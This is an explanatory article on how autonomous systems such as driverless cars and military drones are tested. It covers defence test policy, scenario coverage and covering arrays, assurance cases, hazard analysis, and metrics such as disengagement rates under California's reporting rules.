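# Testing and Evaluating Autonomous Systems: Metrics, Rare Cases and Shared Test Infrastructure

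## What testing an autonomous system involves

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without continuous human control. Driverless cars, delivery drones, uncrewed vessels and some weapons are examples. Testing one means putting it, or parts of it, through chosen situations and recording what it does, to judge whether it is safe and useful enough for a stated job.

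Engineers have long tested cars, aircraft and weapons against written specifications, such as the distance within which a car's brakes must stop it or the range a radio must reach. These tests still apply to an autonomous car's brakes and radio. But the car also chooses its own actions, and those choices are harder to test because the right one depends on circumstances that nobody can fully list in advance. The armed forces and the car industry have both had to work on this problem, under rather different conditions.

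### Autonomy, automation and AI

Automation follows a fixed rule. Cruise control, for example, holds the speed that a driver has set, while the driver steers, watches the road and switches it off in heavy traffic. A driverless delivery car is given only an address and has to work out the rest on the way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for US military test teams, covers machines that act physically and independently. It leaves out automatic systems "without complex rules" and automated aids on equipment that people operate. How complex a system's rules must be for the guidebook to cover it is a matter of judgement.

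Autonomy describes how much of a task people have handed over to a machine, while artificial intelligence (AI) is one way for the machine to carry it out. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that delivers cargo. Its camera software might use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data rather than from a programmer. Its route planner might apply hand-written rules to a road database with live traffic reports. Another program combines the two results and sets the brakes, steering and indicators. A vehicle could be autonomous without using any machine learning.

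Testers measure different things for a component than for the whole system. They can score the camera software alone, for instance by the share of pedestrians it detects in a set of stored images. For the whole car, they need to know whether the parcel arrived, whether the car obeyed traffic law and whether anyone got hurt. A car whose camera software scores well on the stored images can still fail on any of these. Aircraft makers likewise test flight controls as a separate unit, then again in the air as part of the complete aircraft.

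### From sensing to acting

Testers commonly break an autonomous system's work into a repeating cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Military writers call it the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model that first described how people make decisions in combat. Suppose the delivery car reaches roadworks where a worker with a hand-held sign lets traffic through a single lane.

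The car first *senses* the scene. Cameras and other instruments turn light, sound and distance into digital data, with errors that depend on glare, rain, calibration and instrument quality. The car then has to *interpret* the data, recognizing that a shape is a person, that the person holds a sign and that the sign governs this lane. It does this using an internal model of the world, and if that model doesn't include workers who direct traffic, the car may register only a pedestrian standing still. Next the software must *decide* whether to wait, drive on or pull over and call for help, even where one rule (keep to your lane) conflicts with another (follow the worker's directions). Finally the car *acts*, and wet gravel may lengthen the braking distance beyond what the software assumed.

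Each action an autonomous car takes changes what it senses next, because its cameras get a new view and other drivers react to it. A slight delay or a badly calibrated sensor can therefore grow into a serious error as the car continues to sense and act. Testers who feed each component perfect inputs will overrate the system, and the Department of Defense lists system failure despite "fully functioning" components as a risk.

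After a failure, testers also need to know which step of the cycle went wrong. If the car drives past a raised stop sign, the camera may have missed the sign, the system may have misinterpreted it, or the decision software may have given it too little weight. Someone watching from outside the car can't tell which of these happened. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) call much the same steps perception, reasoning and selection in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argue that unless testers can monitor the software's internal states, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

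### The missing operator

Besides steering, a human driver notices when a mirror has come loose, ignores satnav directions that lead into a river, and guesses from a worker's posture that he is about to wave her through. She makes up for many of the car's faults without reporting them.

According to Haugh and colleagues, testers traditionally left many kinds of safety assurance to the training and common sense of operators, both on the test range and in the field. Without an operator, that responsibility moves to the designer, the developer and the tester. A brake test on an ordinary car measures how quickly it stops once the driver presses the pedal. Testers of an autonomous delivery car must also establish whether it brakes at the right moment, detects dirt on its own lens, and aborts the trip when the road ahead no longer matches its map. Older specifications omitted much of this because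 their writers could count on a person to handle it.

Human judgement is fallible. The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill people every year even though the operators are highly trained. Removing the operator eliminates the operator's mistakes, but it also removes a safeguard that is independent of the machine's own faults. Testers also have long experience of how people fail and much less of how new software will fail.

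Autonomous systems may still involve a human. Engineers say the human is *in the loop* if they must approve the machine's choices, *on the loop* if they watch and step in when necessary, and *out of the loop* if they do neither. A vehicle can switch between these arrangements during a single trip. The delivery car might drive itself on clear roads, stop at the roadworks and signal to a remote operator, who steers it through the single lane before it resumes on its own. Testers then have to examine the handovers to and from the operator, and what the car does when nobody answers.

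Assigning a person to supervise an autonomous system may add little protection. In missile defence, the time between detection and impact can be too short for the supervisor to make a considered judgement. Operators in this position may trust the machine blindly or refuse to trust it at all, according to the guidebook, which draws on John Hawley's study of the Patriot air defence system. Anyone who counts the supervisor as a safeguard should therefore test the supervisor and machine together.

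Removing the operator changes the risks of testing. Early software still contains serious bugs and nobody on board can take the controls, but there is also no crew to be killed. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the U.S. Defense Department broaden its test safety policies to reflect this different risk to life, so that it can test more efficiently. The argument is persuasive for a drone above an empty range, but less so for a car on a public street, where most of the people at risk are outside the vehicle anyway.

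### Basic terms

The delivery car can also serve to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The exact version of hardware and software that testers evaluate | This car, with these cameras and Tuesday's software |
| Operating conditions | The places, weather, traffic, threats and tasks that the system must handle; the car industry calls them the operational design domain | City streets, day and night, in rain but not in snow |
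| Scenario | A description of a scene and how it unfolds, precise enough to run as a test | The worker turns the sign to "stop" when the car is 30 metres away |
| Edge case | A rare condition, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system may handle badly | The same scene with low sun behind the worker and a cyclist overtaking |
| Simulation | A computer model that stands in for the system, its surroundings or both | The driving software runs in a modelled street |
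| Track or range test | A physical test on closed ground; carmakers have tracks and armed forces have ranges | A real car approaches a dummy worker |
| Field test | A physical test in the surroundings of actual use | The car makes deliveries on public roads |

An edge case can be a combination of ordinary conditions. Sun, roadworks and cyclists are all common, but the software may fail only when they occur together. Ordinary conditions combine in far more ways than anyone can test, so testers have to choose which combinations to try.

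Testers also have to choose between simulation, a test track and the field. In simulation they can repeat the roadworks scenario thousands of times overnight without danger, but the results are only as accurate as the model. Track tests use real tyres and cameras, but each run takes staff and time, and a dummy has to stand in for the worker. Field tests expose the system to real conditions, including ones nobody thought to model, but testers cannot arrange for the low sun and the cyclist to appear on a given afternoon.

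The "system under test" entry in the table causes a lot of trouble because each test result comes from one version of the system. Developers of autonomous systems may release new software every week or even every day, and a change that improves the handling of roadworks could worsen the handling of roundabouts. After each release, somebody has to decide which of the old results still apply.

### Developmental and operational testing

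Defence organisations divide testing by purpose. *Developmental testing* looks for faults while the designers can still correct them. *Operational testing* judges whether the system's intended users can do their job with it in realistic conditions, and failures count against the system. A developmental team might place the dummy worker in artificial fog repeatedly to find the distance at which the cameras can no longer detect it. An operational team would give several cars to a delivery depot and record how many parcels arrived, how often staff had to step in, and how well they coped when they did.

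The two activities correspond loosely to what the literature often calls verification and validation. Engineers *verify* a system against its specification and *validate* it against what the user needs. A car can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out something the user needs.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational and live fire testing of autonomous military systems. Live fire testing examines how well a system withstands attack and how much damage its weapons do. Testers must judge four qualities where they apply: effectiveness (whether the system accomplishes the mission), suitability (whether a unit can keep it running safely with the people it has), survivability and lethality. They must also assess how well users can predict the system's actions and whether they notice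 when it misbehaves. One set of test data, which must include examples unlike the training data, stays hidden from the developers because software tuned to a known test can pass it and still perform poorly on other tasks.

The manual has a large gap, which the department acknowledges. Its procedures centre on supervised learning, where software learns from examples that people have labelled. They don't apply to reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI. The department intends to add these once test methods mature. Until then, a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error in simulation falls at least partly outside the procedures, even if they cover its image recognition, which was trained on labelled images.

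The guidebook, published in September 2025, is the manual's counterpart for developmental testing, but it offers guidance rather than imposing duties. Its main proposal is to test continuously from early research until after the system enters service. Military programmes have usually tested in stages, starting with the manufacturer, followed by the government's developmental testers and then the operational testers. This sequence assumes that the design does not change after delivery, which is untrue of software that changes weekly. The department admits that continuous testing brings speed and quality into conflict, because evaluators must deliver results soon enough to be useful without weakening the basis for their conclusions.

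### The defence and automotive programmes

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack an unintended target. It requires realistic testing, senior review before development and again before use, and new tests after changes to show that safety features still work. It formally applies only to weapons, but the department recommends its principles for other autonomous systems too.

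The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition. The American one may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that merges sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. Testers would then have to evaluate a far larger system. CNAS prefers to avoid debating definitions and to identify systems by the features that make them hard to test.

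The department's name has also changed. Its press release on the 2023 version of the directive, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, is now in an archive kept by the Department of War. The directive, the manual and the guidebook all use the older name, Department of Defense.

In the United States, a car manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and may then sell them. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can investigate and require recalls afterwards. In the European Union and many other markets, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The American system leaves more of the initial judgement to the manufacturer, so evidence from the road after release is more important.

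Testers of driverless cars have plenty of evidence from real use. Driverless taxi fleets cover millions of miles on public roads, and the American regulator publishes reports of crashes that involve automated driving. But companies keep most of their driving logs private, and it may be impossible to tell from a short crash report why the software acted as it did. Defence testers have even less to work with. A new military system may go through only a few live trials before commanders want to use it, and conditions in war may be very different from those on the test range.

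Military systems also face opponents who can make rare conditions common. On the road, low sun behind a worker with a sign remains rare, which limits the harm. But an enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of paint confuses a drone's cameras will paint it on every vehicle, so the past frequency of a condition is a poor guide to how often it will occur in use. Haugh and colleagues judged rare but catastrophic failures harder to avoid in defence than in commercial settings, and gave this as a reason for testers to play the attacker.

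Secrecy makes military autonomous systems harder to test. Adversaries conceal their equipment and tactics and plant false information about them, so testers must partly guess which threats to include in a scenario. Classification restricts who may see the results. The Department of Defense also expects that some of its suppliers will declare important data proprietary and withhold them from government evaluators.

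## Setting out what the tests must show

The Department of Defense's guidebook shows how requirements for autonomous behaviour go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. One team might write everything down, including "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". A tool is an object, so no arm can meet both requirements. The team might then list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that could turn up on a workbench, and an arm that knocked over an unlisted cup of coffee would still pass. Another team might delete every line that looks untestable until only a general aim remains, such as that the arm shall work safely, which is too vague for the designer to know what to build or the tester to know what to measure.

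Both teams have trouble because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, a car should brake hard for a child but not for a plastic bag. The guidebook therefore calls for requirements that specify which decisions the machine must make, what information it needs to make them, how to judge them, and under what conditions all this applies.

For the arm, the result might be a requirement that it touch only the named tool and the surface under it, and stay two centimetres away from everything else, including things it cannot identify. If it can't reach the tool within these limits, it must stop and signal within five seconds. These requirements apply on a lit bench with nobody in reach. A tester can check them by putting a cup next to the tool and seeing whether the arm complies.

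The guidebook also advises engineers to specify the result and leave the method open, because they often copy how people do a task without noticing. For example, a driver looks over her shoulder before reversing, but a car with a rear camera doesn't need to. Sometimes the method does matter, and a drone that reaches its destination by flying through airspace reserved for friendly aircraft has not done the job properly.

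### From a mission to pass criteria

The aim for the delivery car might be to "deliver parcels safely in the city". A test team first breaks this into tasks, such as leaving the depot, following a route, getting past roadworks, finding the address and handing over the parcel. For each task, the team asks what the car must do, where, when, with whom and how. The guidebook recommends storyboards, which the team checks with future users. A depot worker reading one might notice that nobody has decided what the car does when the customer is out.

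Next the team describes the operating conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a worker stops the car at roadworks in the rain". A *logical* scenario gives ranges, such as 10 to 80 metres between car and worker and up to 10 millimetres of rain an hour. A *concrete* scenario gives one value for each, such as 30 metres and 4 millimetres, and is the only kind a team can run. Standard file formats exist for these scenarios, which helps organisations share them. The ranges need more justification than they usually get, because a team that sets the shortest distance at 30 metres excludes the worker who steps out from behind a van closer to the car.

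A pass criterion then combines a measurement, a limit and the conditions in which the limit holds. For example, the car might have to stop at least two metres short of the worker whenever the sign turns at 30 metres or more, at speeds up to 30 km/h and within the stated range of rain. The guidebook suggests basing limits on the standards that trained human operators already have to meet, though it notes that such standards may not exist for a given task and that some need an expert to interpret them. They can also leave out mistakes that people hardly ever make but a machine might. Driving examiners, for instance, don't check whether a candidate can tell a real stop sign from a photograph of one on a billboard.

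Criteria for what the system must never do are much harder to test. Tate (2019) observes in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that military testing has mostly established what a system can do. For safety-critical equipment, confirming what it won't do matters more, and Tate places autonomy closer to that group. One successful delivery is enough to show that the car can deliver a parcel, but even after many deliveries it could still hit a worker. A testable claim therefore has to specify a rate of failure, a set of conditions, or both.

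### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe and effective enough for a stated use. Tate stresses that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". For example, a team could submit ten thousand hours of driving logs without explaining why they show that the car is safe enough to drive in the rain.

The usual method is to start with one broad claim and divide it until each part is narrow enough to test. For example, the claim that the car can safely deliver parcels in this city at up to 50 km/h depends partly on the narrower claim that it stops for anyone directing traffic. Suppose image tests show that the cameras recognize a worker's sign at 60 metres, simulation shows that the software triggers braking within one second, and track tests show that the car needs 25 metres to stop on a wet road. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres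 in that second, so it stops after 39 metres, 21 metres before reaching the worker. The argument needs this calculation because none of the three results shows on its own that the car stops in time.

The team also has to look for reasons the claim might be false, called defeaters. Mud on the lens could cut the 60 metres to 30. The brake tests may have used new tyres, and the image tests may have used last month's software. The team can answer each defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim, for instance by keeping the car off the road until it has cleaned its lens.

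Tate wants evidence of how the system reached its decisions, as well as of their outcome. If the car stopped because it recognized the sign, it should also stop at roadworks nobody has tested, but if it was responding to the worker's orange jacket, it may not stop for a worker in yellow. He also argues for a single case covering safety, security and reliability, on the ground that the same features of autonomous systems cause problems for all three. He acknowledges that he offers no proof this would be more efficient. It would also require a good deal of reorganization, since different authorities often certify these qualities.

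Assurance cases take time to write and update, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much confidence a large one deserves as a whole. A simpler onboard monitor that can override the main software before it breaks a safety limit reduces how much the team must prove about that software. The team must then prove that the monitor works, and Tate points out that the monitor's interactions with the main software need testing too.

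### Approving one task at a time

An authority can use *task-based certification* to approve a system for particular tasks instead of the whole mission at once. It adds other tasks as evidence arrives, much as a trainee pilot gains one qualification after another. The delivery car might start with daytime deliveries on mapped streets and get permission for night work six months later. The depot can use the car sooner, and the authority can refuse tasks that have too little evidence to support them.

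The guidebook describes several drawbacks of the method. Every task needs its own realistic scenarios and measures, along with simulators, test sites and experts. Assessors may disagree about whether the car handled a complicated situation well. The method also assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, which is unnecessary for a machine that only does one job.

The comparison with human trainees also has limits. A driver who learns to use motorways doesn't usually forget how to park, but a software update can make a car worse at tasks it could already do, so the authority may have to reconsider certificates it has already granted after each update. Tasks can also occur together, and a car with separate approvals for roadworks and for night driving has not shown that it can handle roadworks at night.

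### What coverage counts

Once the claims are clear, the team needs to know the *coverage* of its tests, meaning the share of the operating conditions they have reached. *SCOUT* (2025) proposes a way to assess coverage in driving data that includes the surroundings, the behaviour of others and possible hazards. It also notes that exposing a system to every unsafe event is impractical.

Programmers also use "coverage" to mean *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that ran during the tests. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions statement, branch, condition and decision versions. Branch coverage records whether the tests took both paths wherever the program chooses between two. According to the guidebook, code coverage is important for software components but doesn't show whether testers have examined the whole system adequately. A typical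 neural network for recognizing images performs the same calculations on every picture, so testing it on one photograph of an empty street can run nearly all of its code.

Tests cannot cover every combination of operating conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of them. Its list of weather factors alone has ten entries: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. If testers allow each factor only four levels, such as no, light, moderate and heavy rain, there are 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all day and night on one track would take about 20 years. Fifteen factors give over a billion combinations and twenty give over a trillion, even without counting what other traffic might do.

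### Covering pairs of conditions

Most failures don't depend on all ten factors. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and that it has seen none involving more than six. Testers can therefore find many faults by testing every pair of levels from different factors together in at least one run. Computer scientists call a list of runs with this property a covering array.

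Suppose, for example, that rain, low sun, a cyclist and roadworks can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. Five runs are enough to cover every way that any two of these conditions can be present or absent. One run has none of the four conditions, and each of the others leaves out a different one. Rain without a cyclist, for instance, occurs in the run that leaves out the cyclist. Five is the smallest number that works, as NIST explains in its introduction to covering arrays. But none of the five runs includes all four conditions.

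Ten factors at four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for 720 in total. Covering a single pair takes 16 runs, and covering all 45 takes more. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the proven minimum for seven such factors, and ten factors need at least as many. *Profiles of covering arrays of strength two* (Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez, 2013) gives a list of 26 runs that covers every pair for fifteen factors, and deleting five of its columns leaves a list for ten. The shortest list for ten factors therefore has between 21 and 26 runs, which would take about four hours on the track instead of 20 years.

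Those 26 runs cover a much smaller share of larger combinations. The table gives the maximum share they could cover, since each run includes only one combination of settings for any group of factors.

| Factors that must coincide | Combinations of levels | Runs needed, at least | Largest share that 26 runs can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 21 | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 41% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 10% |
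| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

Some failures occur only when four conditions are present together. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes an error in a medical device that appeared only when the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A list that covers only pairs would probably miss it. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where safety requires it, and cites studies in which this found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. For the ten weather factors, that means between several hundred and many thousands of runs, which suits a simulator much better than a track, where testers also can't control the weather.

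Adding factors to such a list adds few test runs, but adding levels adds many. The number of runs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors, but with the number of levels raised to the power of the number of factors tested in combination. NIST advises keeping each factor below about ten levels. Testers of driverless cars must therefore divide continuous quantities, such as the angle of the sun, into a few steps, and they can miss a failure that occurs only between two steps.

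It is uncertain how far the six-factor limit applies to autonomous systems. NIST lists databases, finance, telecommunications, industrial controls and aerospace among the main uses of its method. Programs in these fields often compare separate inputs with fixed values. Camera software trained on images responds to patterns across thousands of pixels, and it isn't obvious what would count as a "factor". Pair coverage can catch simple faults in such a system with few tests, but the limit of six is not guaranteed to hold.

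### Designed experiments and sequential testing

A covering array helps testers discover whether a failure occurs. To measure how much each condition matters, they use a *designed experiment*, which varies several factors according to a plan that lets them separate the effects. Say the car recognizes the worker's sign at 80 metres in good conditions, at 70 in rain and at 60 in low sun. Testers who had changed only one condition at a time would add the two losses and expect 50 metres in rain and low sun together. A designed experiment includes runs with both, and might show that the figure is 20 because the wet road reflects the sun into the camera. NIST (2016) describes combinatorial testing as an extension of the older method of designed experiments. Defence Department regulations already require scientific test design of this kind.

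Testers can save more runs by choosing each one in the light of earlier results, which is called *sequential testing*. Suppose the car misses the sign when fog cuts visibility to 20 metres and reads it at 100. The team tries 60 metres, where the car succeeds, then 40, where it fails, then 50. Five runs have located the limit to within ten metres, and testing every ten metres from the start would have taken nine. (In practice the team repeats runs, because results near the limit vary.)

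The guidebook recommends the same approach on a larger scale. Testers begin with many cheap simulated runs on one component, discard conditions where the result is predictable, and save the expensive physical tests for conditions where it is uncertain. They can also use Bayesian statistics, which combine what they believed before a test with its results. Because the runs are concentrated in conditions where the system performs poorly, the raw share of failures overstates how often it would fail in ordinary use.

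Tate doubts that designed experiments are enough for autonomous systems, because testers don't know all the factors and can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly between the points they test. In the fog example, the car might also miss the sign at 80 metres because fog of exactly that density scatters the light from its headlights. A team that had narrowed its search to between 40 and 60 metres would miss this failure. Tate mentions a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that adds tests wherever simulated performance changes abruptly while still sampling everywhere else, an early example of automated search for failures. The tool helps testers find abrupt changes in behaviour, but it doesn't account for factors they have left out.

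### Factors that nobody listed

A coverage score depends on which features are counted as well as on the tests themselves. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates programs that generate test scenarios by averaging six marks, each between 0.10 and 1.00, and multiplying the result by 100. The marks are for road types, vulnerable road users, the complexity of the road layout, the complexity of interactions, how well users can control the scenarios, and variety in traffic rules. Weather and light have no mark of their own. A program with the lowest mark for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and full marks for the rest would still score 85.

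ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on hazards that arise without any part breaking, deals with this problem explicitly. As Hodge and colleagues explain, it sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. Engineers must show that the car handles the known dangers and must also look for unknown ones, but this requirement doesn't specify where to look.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, examines the system's own control decisions. It works backwards from the losses to be avoided, so it doesn't depend on a list of conditions. The analysts first name the losses, such as an injured worker, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the remote operator. For each control action, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, perform it at all, mistime it, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Finally,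 they ask what could cause each unsafe case. Braking for the worker's sign is unsafe if the car brakes too late or releases the brake too soon, perhaps because a passing lorry hides the worker and the software concludes that he has left. A list of conditions might not have included a lorry hiding the worker after the car has stopped.

The guidebook reports a trial of STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts applied it after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. In some cases the procedure for passing control between human and machine was ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might itself be unsafe. This is good evidence that the ordinary reviews had missed problems, but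 it does not show how many of the 50 would have caused an accident. STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results vary with the skill of the people involved. Hodge and colleagues note that it can also generate a very large number of scenarios, only a small portion of which are edge cases.

Code coverage can also help check the list of inputs. If tests cover every combination of the listed inputs and part of the program still never runs, NIST concludes that the list needs revision. For example, the unused code might handle hail, which nobody listed. This check works for hand-written rules but is nearly worthless for a neural network, because all of its code runs in any weather.

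Field use exposes systems to conditions that no analyst thought of. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, calls it a certainty that AI in use will meet conditions absent from its training data. It proposes recording those encounters, retraining the software and testing it again on both old and new conditions. Some car companies keep the volume of data manageable by selectively saving it when the software and the human driver disagree, but this method requires a driver. Commercial systems for this work also often need a constant, fast data connection, which the report expects to be unavailable in most Air Force operations, especially in a conflict.

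Testers can also use field data to estimate how much their list leaves out. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that De Gelder and colleagues proposed: the share of the operating conditions that the recorded driving covers, and the share of the recorded driving that fits some category in the testers' catalogue of scenarios. If 950 of 1,000 recorded hours fit, testers can look for missing categories in the remaining 50. But broad categories can inflate the second share. For example, "pedestrian beside the road" would include the worker with the sign, so that case would count as covered.

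Testers can also estimate how often new conditions will appear. If the logs contain 2,000 encounters with roadworks, sorted into types, and 40 of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is roughly 40 in 2,000, or 2%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. As the logs grow, the team can track the fall in this figure and decide when it is low enough to stop adding types. The estimate assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. That is reasonable for roadworks in a city over the next few months, but not for a military drone whose opponents keep inventing new decoys.

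## Measuring autonomy and the quality of its decisions

Coverage shows which conditions a system has met in testing, but not how well it behaved in them. Testers have many metrics for behaviour, and people often use the wrong one for the question they want to answer. A driverless car can have a high automation level, go thousands of miles between human interventions and still make poor decisions.

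### Levels of autonomy

The best-known scale, standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, divides the work of driving between person and machine. At Level 0 the driver does all of it, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both, while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving within its operating conditions. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may still have to take over when the system requests it, but a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 car can do this wherever a human could drive.

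The manufacturer assigns a system's automation level by stating what the system should do and who deals with failures, not by calculating it from test results. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bases its permits on these statements. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules it adopted in 2026, defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" working at Levels 3 to 5. A company that wants to test with nobody in the driver's seat must certify that its system meets the description of Level 4 or 5. The DMV can check a vehicle's classification against demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage, but this only determines which rules apply.

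A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be Level 4. If the taxi hit something every week, it would still be Level 4, but it would be a bad Level 4 car. The level is still useful for planning tests, because a Level 3 car must be tested on handing control to a person and a Level 4 car on stopping safely.

NIST led the development of Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a broader framework for uncrewed systems of all kinds. It scores the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's independence from humans. Assessors break the mission into tasks and score each task on measures such as the roughness of the terrain or the share of time an operator spends on it. Unlike the SAE levels, ALFUS therefore distinguishes the shuttle from the taxi.

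Averaging the three scores would lose that gain. On a scale from 0 to 10, a robot that plans an elaborate search of an empty warehouse might score 8 for mission, 2 for environment and 5 for independence, while one that follows a simple route across rubble might score 2, 8 and 5. Both average 5, though neither could do the other's job. Even the separate scores mainly measure how hard the robot's job is and how little help it has, rather than how often it succeeds.

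In *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, a briefing from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Scheidt (2016) calls measuring the level of autonomy "not useful". Scheidt would instead measure a system's decisions in the context of the vehicle and the conditions at the time. This is the better approach for evaluators because the right action depends on the circumstances.

### How often people step in

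A *disengagement* is an event in which a human, or the system itself, ends autonomous control. Testers usually divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements. From 2014, California required companies to report their disengagements every year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the total distance covered by test vehicles in the last full reporting year. The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out vehicles in commercial service, which are often the most mature.

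People still compare disengagement figures. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the developer Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain the drop, but so could harder streets or more careful safety drivers.

The route alone can greatly change the disengagement rate. Suppose the delivery car needs help once every 2,000 miles on quiet streets and once every 200 miles in the city centre. If it drives 8,000 miles on quiet streets and 2,000 in the centre, it has 4 + 10 = 14 disengagements, or one every 714 miles. If the same software drives 2,000 miles on quiet streets and 8,000 in the centre, it has 1 + 40 = 41, or one every 244 miles.

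Safety drivers affect the score as much. Suppose that over 10,000 miles a car makes 5 dangerous mistakes and gets into 45 situations that look doubtful but would end well. A driver who takes over in all 50 cases produces a score of 200 miles per disengagement, while one who waits until the danger is plain and takes over 10 times produces a score of 1,000. The second driver makes the car look five times better while exposing the public to more risk. An inattentive driver who misses a dangerous mistake also raises the score, unless the car crashes.

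The figure is more useful inside one company, where testers can hold the routes and the drivers' instructions constant while comparing two versions of the software. Even then, they need to review what would have happened without each takeover, because one that prevents a collision matters more than many needless ones.

A car with nobody in the driver's seat gets help over a data link. California distinguishes a *remote driver*, who steers and brakes from a distance, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information, advice or a new task but doesn't drive it. Useful measures include requests per hour, the time each one takes and how long the car waits for an answer. If each of 100 cars makes two requests an hour and each request takes 90 seconds, the fleet generates 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five assistants constantly busy. Demand can exceed this average, for example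 when a power cut turns off every traffic light in a district and all the cars request help at once.

A low rate of requests for help may mean that the car copes well, or that it doesn't detect situations it can't handle. A car that asks about an ambiguous hand signal at the roadworks is safer than one that guesses.

### What California now collects

California has replaced its disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April, and the reporting duties for test vehicles began 120 days after the rules took effect. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Separate DMV rules cover vehicles in commercial service.

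| Report | What triggers it | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a safety driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
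| Distance | Any autonomous driving on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collision | A crash that federal rules make reportable | On the federal timetable | On the federal timetable |

Some of the required details make the figures more informative than a count alone. For an immobilization, the company must state how long the car stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. For a system failure, the company must give a cause in plain language, and it must report the failure even if a simulation predicted that no crash would have followed.

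The new measure removes a lot of noise but gives companies more discretion, because they have to judge whether the driver was responding to a malfunction. If the car edges towards a cyclist while every part works as designed, and the driver takes over as a precaution, a company could plausibly leave the takeover out of its report, even though this is the kind of bad decision that testers look for. Industry commenters had asked for the change, partly to avoid reporting takeovers that had nothing to do with safety.

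A company must describe in its safety case what triggers a request for remote assistance, how fast assistants respond, and the average and longest delays on the communication link. But none of the regular reports counts these requests, so a car that needs remote advice fifty times a day and continues driving each time will not appear in the monthly figures.

### Judging the decision itself

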